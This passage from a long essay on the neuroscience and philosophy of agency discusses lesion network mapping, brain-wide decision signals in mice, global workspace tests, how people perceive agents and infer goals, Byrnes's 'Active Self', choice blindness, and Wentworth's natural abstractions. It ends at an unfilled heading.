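Each disorder also had a comparison group. Patients with one-sided weakness can't move normally but still want to, and their 25 lesions had weaker connections to the anterior cingulate. Patients with hemichorea make involuntary movements on one side but still feel responsible for them, and their 39 lesions had weaker connections to the precuneus. Darby and colleagues also checked 16 places where stimulation had altered the experience of willing or controlling a movement, and found that 15 belonged to a common network that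 overlapped the other two.

Darby and colleagues acknowledge one conceptual weakness. An alien limb patient who says "I didn't do that" about an involuntary movement may be right. Hemichorea patients, who feel responsible for movements they can't help, may be the ones whose sense of agency is impaired. Akinetic mutism is also ambiguous, because a patient may lack the motivation to move, the ability to select a movement, or the ability to start it.

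The bigger problem is the disputed mapping method. van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping*, showed that its steps reduce to simple addition. If $C(i,r)$ is the strength of the connection between places $i$ and $r$ in healthy brains, and patient $s$ has a lesion at place $i_s$, then the score of place $r$ on the final map is, leaving aside any threshold,

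$$\text{map}(r)=\sum_{s=1}^{S}C(i_s,r)$$

Suppose one area's connection with the rest of the brain averages 0.5 and another's averages 0.1. With 28 lesions scattered at random, the first area will score about 14 and the second about 2.8. The map will mostly reflect which areas have strong connections in everyone, whatever was wrong with the patients.

This matters for Darby's study because van den Heuvel and colleagues re-examined its map of disrupted agency. They moved the lesions around the cortex at random 1,000 times, and the new maps had a median correlation of 0.75 with the original. When they used completely random locations, the median was 0.84. They also found that the anterior cingulate is among the regions that appear most often in published maps of conditions as different as migraine and addiction.

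Darby and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism. They note that the precuneus spot they found has relatively few connections with the rest of the brain, and that their comparison groups should remove any general bias. The comparisons are the best evidence in the study. But if hemichorea and alien limb syndrome tend to follow damage in different places, that alone could make the maps differ.

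The link between akinetic mutism and the anterior cingulate doesn't depend on the disputed method, since some of the patients had damage there. But volition may not be located in that region. Surgeons sometimes destroy part of the anterior cingulate to treat depression, obsessive-compulsive disorder or chronic pain, and these patients lose much less initiative than stroke patients do. Darby and colleagues suggest that the area may already have been working badly in psychiatric patients, which is plausible for depression but less obviously so for chronic pain. They also leave open whether volition depends on one region that distant lesions disturb or is a property of the whole network, in which case there would be no reason to expect a module for it in one place.

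### Necessary for agency without being an agent

Even if the anterior cingulate turns out to be necessary for self-started action, it might not choose anything. An ignition key is necessary for driving, but it doesn't determine the route. A car also won't start without fuel or a charged battery, just as patients can lose their initiative after damage to the thalamus or the brainstem.

When brain damage stops all action, we can't tell whether the damaged tissue chose the person's goals or only helped start actions. Partial damage is more informative. If the tissue had been choosing goals, we might expect the person to pursue strange or badly chosen ones with their usual energy. Abulia instead reduces action of every kind, which looks more like trouble starting actions than trouble choosing goals.

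The stimulation results also look more like starting an action than choosing one. Parvizi's patients felt determined to overcome a challenge although they weren't facing one. Fried's patients felt an urge to move a body part although they had no reason to move it, and which part it was depended on where the electrode was. A decision-maker should be able to compare moving with staying still based on what the person wants, and these experiments didn't test that.

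Alien limb syndrome may count against the idea of a single module that wills and selects actions. If a hand can make a purposeful movement that its owner doesn't feel he willed, then whatever selected the movement can work without that feeling. Schaefer, Heinze and Galazky (2010), in *Alien Hand Syndrome*, scanned a patient whose left hand sometimes moved by itself. The unwanted movements activated the primary motor cortex, the premotor cortex, the precuneus and the right inferior frontal gyrus. Deliberate movements of the same hand produced a similar pattern, but without the frontal gyrus activation, so mostly the same machinery seems to have produced both.

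That evidence comes from one patient, and *A Critical Review of Alien Limb-Related Phenomena* reports that the few fMRI studies of the disorder contradict one another. In a patient with parietal damage, for instance, only the primary motor cortex was active, but his hand was writhing rather than making a purposeful movement. A group study described in *Alien limb syndrome* linked the severity of the disorder to changes in an area just in front of the supplementary motor area and in its connections.

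A hand that grasps whatever comes near may only be responding to cues, like an overtrained rat acting out of habit, even though it seems to be a sub-agent with goals its owner doesn't share. To pass the test of flexibility, it would have to stop grasping, without its owner's help, once grasping had bad results.

The feeling of intending doesn't seem to have a single location either. *Impaired awareness* cites evidence that after a parietal stroke, people report the start of an intention later than usual, closer to the movement. Noel, Bockbrader and colleagues (2025), in *Neuronal responses in the human primary motor cortex*, found that responses in the motor cortex coincided with the moment an intention seemed to begin. Several areas may contribute to the feeling, or one may produce it and the others follow.

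### Decisions across the mouse brain

If one part of the brain made decisions, researchers recording from every area during a decision might see the decision appear there first and then spread. The International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration between laboratories in Europe and the United States, has come closest to recording this widely. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) describes recordings from 279 brain areas in 139 mice, made with 699 probes. The probes picked up 621,733 separate signals, many of which combined the activity of several neurons. Of these, 75,708 came from well-isolated single neurons, and the main analyses used 62,857 of them in 201 areas.

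The mice saw a striped patch on the left or right of a screen and turned a small wheel with their front paws to bring it to the centre. A correct turn earned a drop of water, and a wrong turn led to a burst of noise and a two-second wait. The patch was sometimes faint or invisible, but for long runs of trials it was on one side 80% of the time, so a mouse could do better than chance by learning which side was more likely. The mice chose correctly on 81% of all trials and on 59% of those with an invisible patch.

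Meshulam and colleagues looked for neurons whose activity differed between left and right choices in the tenth of a second before the wheel moved. They compared trials that were alike in other ways, to exclude neurons that merely responded to the patch. About 4% of neurons distinguished the choices, compared with 0.5% that distinguished the side of the patch just after it appeared. The choice neurons were spread across the brain, with the strongest signals in the midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum and relatively weak ones in much of the cortex. Some of the earliest choice signals appeared almost simultaneously in the thalamus and in several areas towards the back of the cortex. The researchers could decode the speed of the wheel from 163 of the 201 areas, and the reward, or the licking that came with it, from nearly all of them.

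Meshulam and colleagues conclude that their data rule out a model in which only a few brain systems produce the behaviour. That seems too strong, because one area could make the decision and send it to the others, and the signal would then appear throughout the brain. They acknowledge that the signals may include copies of the movement command, and that they can't tell what each area contributes. However, they also cite studies in which researchers silenced areas with decision signals and the animals' behaviour hardly changed. Together with the lack of an area where the signals clearly appear first, this makes a single decision-maker in the mouse brain unlikely, though a correlational study can't exclude one.

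Signals are also widespread in newer recordings. In *Neuropixels 1536 Channel Quad Base probe reveals brain-wide communication*, Chang, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) trained mice to make complicated lick sequences and could read the details of the movements from activity in more than 20 brain regions.

It is harder to say what this means for people, because researchers can record from single human neurons only in a few patients, usually with epilepsy, and only where doctors have a medical reason to place electrodes. People also have a much larger prefrontal cortex than mice and might rely on it more.

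The task is an even bigger limitation. The mice had practised for many sessions, and each recorded session averaged 645 trials. Nobody devalued the water to check whether the turns were still goal-directed, so some of them may have been habits. Even if none were, the mice only had to decide where a patch was, whereas the dieter has to decide whether to eat a cake she has already found. A brain could spread decisions about where something is across many areas while relying on fewer areas to decide whether to pursue it.

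### What frontal control adds

If the brain has a central decision-maker, it is most likely in the prefrontal cortex. This region, along with parts of the parietal and cingulate cortex, is more active when people have to follow an unfamiliar rule or resist a habit. People with frontal damage can sometimes state a rule correctly while breaking it, so the prefrontal cortex seems to do more than store rules.

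Earl Miller and Jonathan Cohen proposed in 2001 that the prefrontal cortex keeps the current goal or rule active and sends extra support to the pathways that fit it. In the toy version of the basal ganglia, the request to eat cake beat the request to leave the kitchen by 0.8 to 0.5. If keeping her diet in mind adds 0.4 to the dieter's request to leave, that request rises to 0.9 while the request to eat cake stays at 0.8. The brake on leaving is then 0.85 − 0.9 = −0.05, so she leaves. The extra support changes the outcome without an inner judge choosing between the requests.

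Control can also have several levels. William Bechtel and Linus Huang (2022), in *Philosophy of Neuroscience*, give the example of children who learn to speak softly indoors and soon discover that the rule applies only when an adult is nearby. Being indoors determines how loudly they speak, and whether an adult is nearby determines whether being indoors matters. Similarly, the dieter may refuse cake except on birthdays.

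The highest level need only represent the broadest context, and something has to select that context too, so it need not be a supreme controller. A birthday card can remind the dieter of the exception without any decision on her part. In some models, the loops through the basal ganglia also regulate what the prefrontal cortex keeps active, so control runs in both directions. Damage to the prefrontal cortex could therefore ruin her self-control even if no part of it decided what she should want.

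### Control without anyone at the top

Bechtel and Huang generalise this picture to the whole nervous system. They contrast a pyramid, in which a central executive directs local controllers, with a *heterarchy*, a network of controllers that constrain one another without any one being in charge. They argue that the brain is a heterarchy. For example, the hypothalamus contains separate controllers for feeding and for the daily rhythm of sleep, and the cortex can't directly change that rhythm. A traveller with jet lag can't decide to be sleepy at ten, though she can decide to go out into the daylight to help her rhythm adjust.

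They attribute this to evolution. When a control system fails in some situation, a new connection that happens to help tends to survive, much as a programmer patches old code instead of rewriting it. After many such patches, there is no reason to expect a hierarchy with one system at the top.

A heterarchy still has to produce coherent behaviour. Bechtel and Huang point out that all the controllers get feedback from the same world, that hormones and other widely released chemicals reach many of them at once, and that neighbouring controllers influence one another directly. In the leech, each cluster of nerve cells along the body can decide between swimming and crawling, but the clusters affect one another until they all reach the same decision. In vertebrates, the basal ganglia also help by selecting among the controllers' signals for action.

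They also think that such a network could be intelligent in the way that voters can be. If three controllers each have an 80% chance of being right and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

$$0.8^3+3\times0.8^2\times0.2=0.896$$

Controllers in one brain are not fully independent, because they share eyes, ears and memories and so will often make the same mistake. If they always did, the majority would be right only 80% of the time, no more often than a single controller. Voting also works better when there is a right answer, such as whether a shape is a predator, than when the controllers want different things. Suppose one controller's order of preference is cake, nap, walk, another's is nap, walk, cake, and a third's is walk, cake, nap. Two of the three prefer cake to a nap, two prefer a nap to a walk, and two prefer a walk to cake, so there is no majority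 winner. A circuit that compares the strengths of requests avoids this problem, because strengths can be ranked on a single scale.

Bechtel and Huang's account doesn't require a central decision-maker, but it doesn't rule one out. The examples from the hypothalamus show that the cortex doesn't control everything, but the cortex might still make the final decision about whether to eat cake. The best reason to doubt this is that the proposed mechanisms can work without it. The controllers also don't have to be sub-agents, since a cluster of cells that regulates sleep can constrain the rest of the brain without having any beliefs about it.

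### The global workspace as a shared channel

Global workspace theory, the source of the workspace in Sotala's model of inner parts, can sound as if it describes a central decision-maker. Bernard Baars proposed it, and Stanislas Dehaene and others developed it into a theory of the brain. It holds that specialised processes work unconsciously and in parallel, and that the workspace broadcasts only a few contents at a time to all of them. In Dehaene's version, the prefrontal cortex has a leading role in this broadcast.

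But the workspace is a channel. When the smell of cake enters it, the dieter can talk about the cake, remember her diet and plan a way out of the kitchen, because the processes that do these things now have the same information. The workspace needn't do any of them itself. *Insights into conscious cognitive information processing* argues against Baars that a workspace that only holds information for a few seconds can't solve complex problems. This may be a fair objection to his account of consciousness, but it also explains why the workspace isn't a homunculus.

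In *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) tested Dehaene's version against *integrated information theory*, which identifies consciousness with a network's ability to influence itself as a unified whole and places that network mainly at the back of the brain. Before collecting the data, they agreed with supporters of both theories on the predictions and on what would count as failure. Researchers with no stake in either theory then tested 256 people: 120 with fMRI, 102 with magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic fields, and 34 with electrodes inside the skull. The participants watched faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds each while looking out for a few targets.

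| What the researchers examined | Integrated information theory | Global workspace theory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where brain activity reveals what people see | Mainly the back of the brain | The prefrontal cortex too | Both areas distinguished faces from objects. Only the back reliably revealed which way a face was turned |
| How activity changes while a picture is visible | It lasts as long as the picture | A prefrontal burst when the picture appears and another when it disappears | 25 of 657 electrodes at the back followed the duration. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pair of bursts |
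| Which areas synchronise | Areas at the back, for as long as the picture lasts | Visual and prefrontal areas, briefly | The planned measure supported neither theory. An exploratory one found brief links with the prefrontal cortex |

Both theories failed important tests. Ferrante and colleagues consider the missing synchrony the most serious problem for integrated information theory, and the missing second burst the most serious one for global workspace theory. The missing burst is hard to dismiss because the same electrodes responded strongly when pictures appeared. Ferrante and colleagues declined to name a winner. Supporters of the workspace theory have published their own interpretation of the data, according to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*.

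The results can't settle whether the brain has a central decision-maker, because the experiment was about seeing and the participants had almost nothing to decide. They do make it less likely that the prefrontal cortex receives everything a person is aware of. It seems to have received information that a picture showed a face, but little about which way the face was turned. If the same is true when the dieter looks at the cake, her prefrontal cortex may work from a rough summary of what she sees, while the details that make the cake hard to refuse stay further back in her brain.

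## How people learn to see agents, including in themselves

People usually feel as if someone inside them makes their decisions, even if no single part of the brain does. They may have learned to recognise agents by watching other people and animals, and then applied the same concept to their own minds. Nobody can see a goal or a belief, so people have to infer them. Experiments with moving shapes show that they need little evidence to do so.

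### Seeing agents in moving shapes

In 1944 the psychologist Fritz Heider and his assistant Marianne Simmel made a short silent film with pieces of cardboard. *Our storytelling nature* (Gottschall, 2021) describes how a big triangle, a small triangle and a small circle move around a rectangle with one side that flaps open and closed. At the end, the circle and the small triangle leave the screen and the big triangle butts against the rectangle.

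In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel showed 34 students a film of moving shapes and asked them to write down what happened. Only one described it almost entirely in geometrical terms. The others wrote about living beings, mostly people. Heider and Simmel told another 36 students to treat the shapes as people and asked what each was like. According to UC San Diego's *Heider-Simmel Response Explorer*, 97% described the big triangle as aggressive, 75% described the circle as timid or averse to fighting, and 61% called the circle female. The instructions required these students to describe people, but didn't specify which shape was aggressive.

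Heider and Simmel arranged the movements of their shapes to suggest a story. Tao Gao, Gregory McCarthy and Brian Scholl (2010) removed the story by making most of the shapes move at random. In one of their experiments, described by Šimkovic and Träuble (2014) in *Perceived displacement explains wolfpack effect*, people used a mouse to steer a green disc away from a white disc that was chasing it, while six other white discs moved at random. The screen also showed seven arrowhead-shaped darts, which people knew to ignore. People escaped less often when the darts all pointed at the green disc than when they pointed at right angles to it. In another experiment, people kept their disc away from the parts of the screen where the darts pointed at it. Gao and his colleagues called this the "wolfpack" effect, because the darts seemed to be hunting together.

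Šimkovic and Träuble found a simpler explanation for the avoidance. The darts turned around a notch near the tail, but people see the centre of a dart as further forward, so when a dart turned to face the green disc, its body seemed to jump slightly towards the disc. In their experiments with 41 students, people no longer avoided the darts when each turned around its perceived centre. This may not explain why darts that people were ignoring made it harder to escape from a different shape. Van Buren, Uddenberg and Scholl (2016), in *Animacy & Action*, also found that people did worse at collecting dots of food with a cursor when irrelevant darts turned to face the cursor. But a dart that seems to jump towards the cursor could distract people whether or not they see it as alive.

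Kawabe (2025), in *Implied object direction from eye location enhances animacy ratings*, found that the position of a shape's eyes could make it seem more alive without making a chase easier to detect. People can also miss a very capable pursuer. *Realistic and complex visual chasing behaviors trigger the perception of intentionality* compared three computer-controlled "wolves", which headed straight for a "sheep", moved to intercept it, or mimicked its movements. People spotted the direct chaser most easily and the mimic least easily, although the mimic caught the sheep nearly every time and the direct chaser was the least successful. People may be looking for a shrinking distance between two shapes, which is a useful sign of pursuit but a poor measure of how well something pursues its goal.

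### Brain regions that respond to agents and to beliefs

Shapes that seem to move by themselves and react to one another activate several parts of the brain, including the medial prefrontal cortex, the fusiform gyrus (which also responds to faces), the posterior superior temporal sulcus, and the temporoparietal junction just behind it. Gao, Scholl and McCarthy (2012) tried to separate seeing that something is alive from working out what it intends. They compared a disc that chased one target throughout with a disc that switched between two. The discs looked equally alive, but the right posterior superior temporal sulcus responded more to the one that switched.

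Thinking about beliefs involves a partly different region. Rebecca Saxe and Nancy Kanwisher (2003) had people read stories about someone with a false belief and stories about an out-of-date photograph. Both kinds of story involve a representation that no longer matches the world, but the temporoparietal junction was more active for the stories about beliefs. Liane Young and her colleagues (2010) then disrupted the right temporoparietal junction with magnetic pulses and asked people for moral judgements. People judged failed attempts to harm more leniently, such as giving a friend a harmless substance believed to be poison. The change was modest, but it suggests that the region helps people take someone's beliefs into account when judging their actions.

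*Fragmentation and multithreading of experience in the default-mode network* (Yazin, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the brain follows agents separately from situations and actions. The study used brain scans of 111 people watching a short film. Three other groups watched the film online and pressed a button when their beliefs changed about the situation (18 people), a character (21) or where an action might take the story (19). The three groups mostly pressed at different times, with correlations of about 0.3 between them.

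| Kind of change | Example | Prefrontal region most active |
|---|---|---|
| State | A room that looked like a bedroom turns out to be a home office | Ventromedial |
| Agent | A friend who seemed content turns out to be unhappy | Anteromedial |
| Action | Lunch at home becomes lunch at a restaurant | Dorsomedial |

Activity in each region also tended to shift just before the volunteers reported a change of the matching kind. The main results held for another 52 people who listened to a story. Since the people in the scanner were only asked to watch or listen, the results can't come from an instruction to think about agents.

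The separation is less clear than the table suggests. One analysis measured how closely activity rose and fell together across viewers. When beliefs about characters changed, the anteromedial region had only a small advantage over the ventromedial one (a difference of 0.03, with a 95% interval from −0.02 to 0.07). The labels are also disputable. *Event Representations and Predictive Processing* associates the dorsomedial region with thinking about other minds and the ventromedial one with motivation and value, as the studies of food choice did. Yazin and colleagues suggest that the ventromedial region's responses to reward may come from its more general role in working out the current situation.

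Wen, Mitchell and Duncan (2020), in *The Functional Convergence and Heterogeneity of Social, Episodic, and Self-Referential Thought*, found much more overlap. They scanned people during six tasks, including reasoning about other minds, remembering their own past, judging whether adjectives described themselves or others, and navigating. The brain maps were broadly similar. We would expect some of this overlap if people understood themselves and others with the same concept of an agent, but it is weak evidence for a shared concept because navigation produced a similar map too. Even strong evidence for a shared concept wouldn't show that any of the brain regions involved is itself an agent.

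### What newborns and chicks prefer

Babies are born with some preferences relevant to seeing agents. *Motion, identity and the bias toward agency* (Fields, 2014) reviews evidence that they turn towards human faces from birth. At two days old, they look longer at an upright "point-light walker" than at an upside-down one. A point-light walker is a film of a moving body in which only a few points are visible. The walker in these experiments was a hen, so the babies are unlikely to have learned this particular movement.

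But even a two-day-old baby has watched people move, so researchers also study chicks hatched in the dark. Giorgio Vallortigara and his colleagues (2005) showed such chicks point-light films as their first sight of anything moving. The chicks preferred to approach a walking hen over points that moved randomly or as a rigid object, but they were just as willing to approach a cat. Elena Mascalzoni and her colleagues (2010) showed newly hatched chicks an object that started moving by itself and struck another, which then moved. The chicks preferred the object that had started by itself.

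This is strong evidence that some sensitivity to animal-like movement doesn't depend on visual experience, at least in chicks. It is much weaker evidence for an innate concept of an agent, because a chick can usually find its mother by approaching anything that moves like an animal, without representing her as wanting something. Chicks are also as drawn to cats as to hens, which suggests that the preference is crude.

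Human infants soon respond to goals as well. In one experiment that Fields describes, babies of six and a half months watched something approach a target by an unnecessary detour. They looked longer, as if surprised, when it was a person or a robot with a human-like face, but not when it was a plain block. In a second experiment, babies reacted the same way to a block if they had first seen it get around an obstacle by two equally good routes. So an object doesn't need a face for infants to treat it as having a goal. Taking different routes to the same end can be enough, but starting to move without a push is not, even at 18 months.

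Fields thinks "agent" may well be an innate category, but he distinguishes a category that guides what a baby sees from a concept a child can consciously think about. He sees no evidence that children have the concept until late in the preschool years, when they learn words for mental states.

Experience clearly contributes to what comes in between. Fields reports that three-month-olds who had practised picking things up with sticky mittens could imitate an adult's grasping, while babies who had the mittens but no practice could not. Children usually start to predict what someone with a false belief will do at about four. Candida Peterson and Michael Siegal (1995) found that deaf children whose families didn't sign fluently often learned to do this years late. Some experiments seem to show babies tracking false beliefs, but other laboratories have had trouble repeating the results.

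A computer model gives some idea of what learning alone could do. Muppidi (2025), in *Learning to See Agents with Deep Variational Inference*, trained a model on images from three video games without labelling the agents. The model learned to represent the agents separately, and it correctly predicted that they would take efficient routes to their goals when the obstacles changed. But Muppidi had designed it to explain the images by hidden actions, an assumption that a baby might have to be born with or learn. The evidence on babies and chicks fits a similar mixture, in which innate preferences direct attention to things that are probably agents, and children then learn what those things want and believe.

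### Inferring a goal from movement

Bayes' theorem shows how an observer could infer a goal from movement alone. Suppose an object is moving along a corridor with door A at one end and door B at the other. It may be a goal-seeker, which moves towards its own door with probability 0.8 at each step. The observer doesn't know which door that is and considers the two equally likely. Or the object may be drifting, in which case it moves towards A with probability 0.5. If it moves towards A on every one of $n$ steps, the evidence favours a goal-seeker by

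$$\frac{P(\text{steps}\mid\text{goal-seeker})}{P(\text{steps}\mid\text{drifter})}=\frac{0.5\times0.8^{n}+0.5\times0.2^{n}}{0.5^{n}}$$

| Steps towards A | Probability if it seeks a goal | Probability if it drifts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.125 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 0.164 | 0.031 | 5.2 |
| 10 | 0.054 | 0.001 | 55 |

The first step is not evidence either way, because an agent heading for an unknown door is as likely to go one way as the other. If the observer initially considered the two kinds of object equally likely, the odds that the object is an agent are about 2 to 1 after three steps and about 55 to 1 after ten. If she expected only one object in ten to be an agent, she should put the chance at about 19% after three steps and 86% after ten.

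She can be confident about which goal the object would have well before she is confident that it has one. After three steps, *if* the object is a goal-seeker, there is a 98% chance that its goal is door A. This may be partly why people who watch the cardboard triangles find it so easy to say what the triangles want.

The calculation compares only the explanations that the observer has thought of. The object might also be a ball on a sloping floor, which rolls towards the lower door with probability 0.95 per step. If either door could be the lower one, ten steps towards A are five to six times as likely from the ball as from the goal-seeker. The observer could tell them apart by putting a wall in the way, because the ball will stop against it, while a goal-seeker may go around. Babies who had seen a block take two routes to its target had better evidence of this kind than babies who had seen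 it take only one. The wall test resembles the criterion of flexibility when consequences change.

Observers can infer beliefs in the same way. Chris Baker and his colleagues (2017) showed people a hungry student who can see a Korean food truck but walks past it to look around a corner. He finds a Lebanese truck there, turns back and goes to the Korean one. People infer that he wanted Mexican food and thought he might find it there, although there was no Mexican truck. A model that assumes the student plans sensibly can work backwards from his route to the desires and beliefs that would explain it. Its inferences matched people's judgements closely for desires and less closely for beliefs.

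Nobody could do this calculation for everything in view, since even eight moving discs make 56 possible pairs of chaser and chased. *The Cognitive Architecture of Perceived Animacy* (Gao, Baker and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes two processes. One searches the whole scene at once for movements that look goal-directed, and the other selects candidates and infers their intentions. If the first process relies on simple cues, that would explain why people can infer goals so well and still be fooled by darts.

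### Byrnes's account of the Active Self

Steven Byrnes, who also proposed the theory of the learning and steering subsystems, thinks that people come to see an agent in their own minds in much the same way. *The Active Self* (Byrnes, 2024) starts with a brain that constantly learns to predict what it will sense next, and considers how well it would predict three things. Someone who handles a rock soon learns to predict it almost perfectly. She can't predict the individual specks of television static, but they don't matter, so she stops paying attention to them. The movements of a live mouse hold her attention, but she never learns to predict them in detail. She can only learn what mice typically do and expect to keep being surprised.

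Byrnes proposes that this expectation of surprise becomes its own concept, which he calls "vitalistic force". People often treat their own reactions as properties of things, as when they call a joke funny or a film scary. In the same way, they treat the mouse's ability to surprise them as something inside the mouse. But when a complicated clock surprises someone who doesn't know how it works, she blames her own ignorance.

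The second ingredient is *wanting*. Someone watching a friend drink coffee can predict that the coffee will end up in his mouth, but not exactly how his hand will move. According to Byrnes, people say something wants a result when they can predict the result better than the path to it.

A child who has learned these concepts can then apply them to her own thoughts. Sometimes an appealing idea comes to mind, followed by plans for making it happen. She can't predict the plans before they occur to her, but she can predict roughly what they will lead to. Her mind therefore behaves like the mouse and the friend with the coffee, so she concludes that something in it wants things. Byrnes calls this supposed inner chooser the *Active Self*. He thinks children probably learn the concept from others first but considers the opposite order plausible too.

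The account also explains why some desires feel like one's own and others feel like intrusions. In *Rooting Out Free Will Intuitions*, Byrnes discusses someone who wants to get out of bed but can't leave a soft pillow. She likes both the thought of *herself* getting up and the feel of the pillow, but only the first is about her. She attributes the first desire to the Active Self and describes the second as an urge that gets in its way. The dieter is in the same position if she likes both the thought of being someone who refuses cake and the smell of the cake. Her brain produces both attractions, and neither has to come from an agent.

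One of Byrnes's examples fits this less neatly. Someone trying to give up smoking takes everything out of a bag, removes a cigarette from the bottom and puts the rest back. He may say he did it "unthinkingly", although he carried out a plan with several steps. Byrnes thinks the smoker means that he wasn't thinking about himself at the time. People may also say "I wasn't myself", as if someone else had briefly taken over.

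### Whether the Active Self corresponds to anything

Byrnes claims that nothing in the world corresponds to the Active Self. The concept is presumably represented in the brain, as a person's concept of lithium batteries is, but he thinks it is no more fundamental to how the brain works than the battery concept. His main reason is that people think of the Active Self as the ultimate source of their actions, with nothing before it that fully causes its choices. Every decision in a brain has earlier causes, so no part of the brain can fit this description.

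He also argues that the feeling of vitality doesn't track unpredictability in the world. A Geiger counter clicks at times that physics can't predict, yet it seems like a mere mechanism. Homer Simpson seems alive even in a repeat, when everything he does is already fixed.

His other evidence is that people's models of themselves vary. The Roman poet Lucretius placed the mind in the chest. Some experienced meditators report that they no longer feel like the author of their actions, yet many go on writing books or pursuing academic careers. Scott Alexander, who reviews Byrnes's theory in *Practically-A-Book Review*, compares the self to a drawing of a staircase that can suddenly seem to turn upside down, even though the drawing hasn't changed. He suggests that a person's interpretation may flip in the same way during a hypnotic trance, from "I am moving my arm" to "the hypnotist is moving my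 arm".

This variety suggests that people can act without the concept, though most of the evidence comes from people's reports of their own experience. The concept could still refer to something real, since a thing can exist even if people don't believe in it.

One reader of Byrnes's essay objected that saying the inner chooser doesn't exist comes dangerously close to saying "I don't exist". Byrnes replies that the Active Self is only one aspect of what people mean by "I", and that he has no interest in arguing about what the self really is. But his conclusion that the chooser doesn't exist depends on a similar question about definitions. People who thought the sun was a god were wrong, but they were still talking about the sun. If "the thing in me that decides" refers to whatever produces a person's deliberate choices, it may refer to her planning and control processes, or simply to her.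 The phrase refers to nothing only if the chooser must, by definition, have no prior causes. Under either definition, the concept gives no reason to expect a special chooser among the parts of the brain.

Other readers didn't recognise the experience. One looked for the chooser after she had ranked her options and before she acted, and in most everyday situations she found nothing. Byrnes limits his account to what he considers the usual self-model. In 2026 he stopped calling the chooser a "homunculus", partly because he had underestimated how much people differ. Nobody has measured how common the self-model he describes is.

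A third objection is that an expectation of surprise doesn't explain why animals seem alive. The reader who raised it thinks people instead start with a ready-made template for minds, perhaps based on their own. Byrnes answers that surprise is only the core of the concept, which picks up other associations, just as "cold" starts as a sensation and comes to describe personalities. He adds that most people see a cockroach as wanting to reach its hiding place but don't credit it with memories or beliefs. He argues that this would be odd if they were applying a full template of a mind.

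The experiments on perception also challenge the role Byrnes gives to surprise. Chicks prefer animal-like movement before they could have learned that animals are surprising. The object that heads for door A on every step looks more like an agent as it becomes more predictable, and people spot the wolf that heads straight for its sheep more easily than cleverer wolves. Byrnes could reply that innate preferences help determine which surprises get attention, and that wanting requires a predictable end. But then surprise is one cue among several, and the idea that people infer goals directly would explain much of the same evidence.

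### Whether people infer the reasons for their own choices

If people understand themselves partly by inference, they should sometimes guess wrong about the causes of their own behaviour. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977) collected evidence that they do. In one of their studies, 52 shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and when asked about it directly, nearly all denied that it had influenced them.

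Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their own choices with the same everyday theories they apply to other people's. Nisbett and Bellows (1977) tested this with students who assessed an applicant for a job at a crisis centre. The students read different versions of her file. Some versions described her as attractive, for example, and some said she had spilled coffee during an interview. The students then estimated how much each detail had influenced them. On most questions, their estimates had little relation to the real effects but closely matched the guesses of people who had never seen the file.

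Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller (1978) objected that this test was unfair. Each student had read only one version, so she couldn't compare her judgement with the one she would have made without the spilled coffee. Ben Newell and David Shanks (2014) made a similar point about the stockings. A shopper who inspects the pairs from left to right, and keeps the latest one unless an earlier one seemed better, will tend to choose the pair on the right. Position affects her choice only through this rule, so she might know how she chose and still truthfully deny that she cared about position.

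Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people can report what they are feeling, what they are attending to and what they plan to do. They denied only that people can observe the processes behind these. On that view, a dieter can know that she wants the cake, but she would have to infer that a part of her is making her want it, because that is a claim about the process.

In *choice blindness* experiments, researchers secretly change the result of someone's choice. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face they found more attractive. On three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed at once on 13% of these trials. Counting everyone who later said they had suspected something, the figure was no more than 26%.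 Some gave reasons that could only apply to the wrong photograph, including one man who said he liked earrings, although the woman he had originally chosen wasn't wearing any.

People defended the swapped photographs with about as much confidence and detail as the ones they had chosen. So a sincere and detailed explanation isn't good evidence that someone remembers their reasons. Michael Gazzaniga had already seen confident explanations like these in split-brain patients, but Johansson's volunteers had ordinary brains.

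The result has other possible explanations. People had seen the faces for only a few seconds and may have forgotten them. They had no reason to expect a trick, and their preference may have been weak. Johansson and his colleagues found that people noticed the switch no more often when the two faces were very different, which counts against simple confusion between the faces. But even if people made up their reasons afterwards, they may have known their real reasons when they chose.

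Claire Petitmengin and her colleagues (2013) repeated the experiment, but before revealing the photograph for some of the choices, an interviewer helped people recall in detail how they had made them. After these interviews, people detected 80% of the swaps. The interviews may have helped partly by making people rehearse the face or by making them suspicious. Still, the result suggests that people often keep more information about their choices than they use when simply asked why. The dieter is therefore likely to give her most reliable report if she describes what she is thinking and feeling while she reaches for the cake. If her therapist asks a week later which part of her made her eat it, she may well have to guess.

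## The argument that agency is a natural abstraction

If people understand themselves using a concept of an agent that they formed largely by watching others, it matters how good that concept is. The concept might be a quirk of human brains, like the tendency to see faces in clouds. Or almost any capable learner might form it, because agents differ from everything else in a way that helps with prediction.

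John Wentworth, an independent researcher, studies the mathematics of abstraction. He calls a summary of a system a *natural abstraction* if many different learners would arrive at it because the structure of the world makes it useful for prediction. Temperature is an example. A gas contains an enormous number of molecules, but anyone who wants to predict what it will do later needs only a few numbers, including its temperature. By contrast, an object made up of a piece of Jupiter, a piece of Mars and a piece of somebody's hat is not a natural abstraction, because nobody has any use for it in making predictions.

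In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a 2022 podcast interview, Wentworth divides his natural abstraction hypothesis into three claims: many kinds of mind converge on roughly the same abstractions, these are mostly the ones humans use, and they consist mostly of information that matters at a distance. Noise wipes out most details of any small region before they can affect anything far away, so only a short summary is available to distant observers. In *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth adds that science could hardly work if such summaries were rare. He also thinks that an agent is an abstraction. If it is a natural one, people could learn to see agents without special machinery for it.

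### The two conditions on a natural latent

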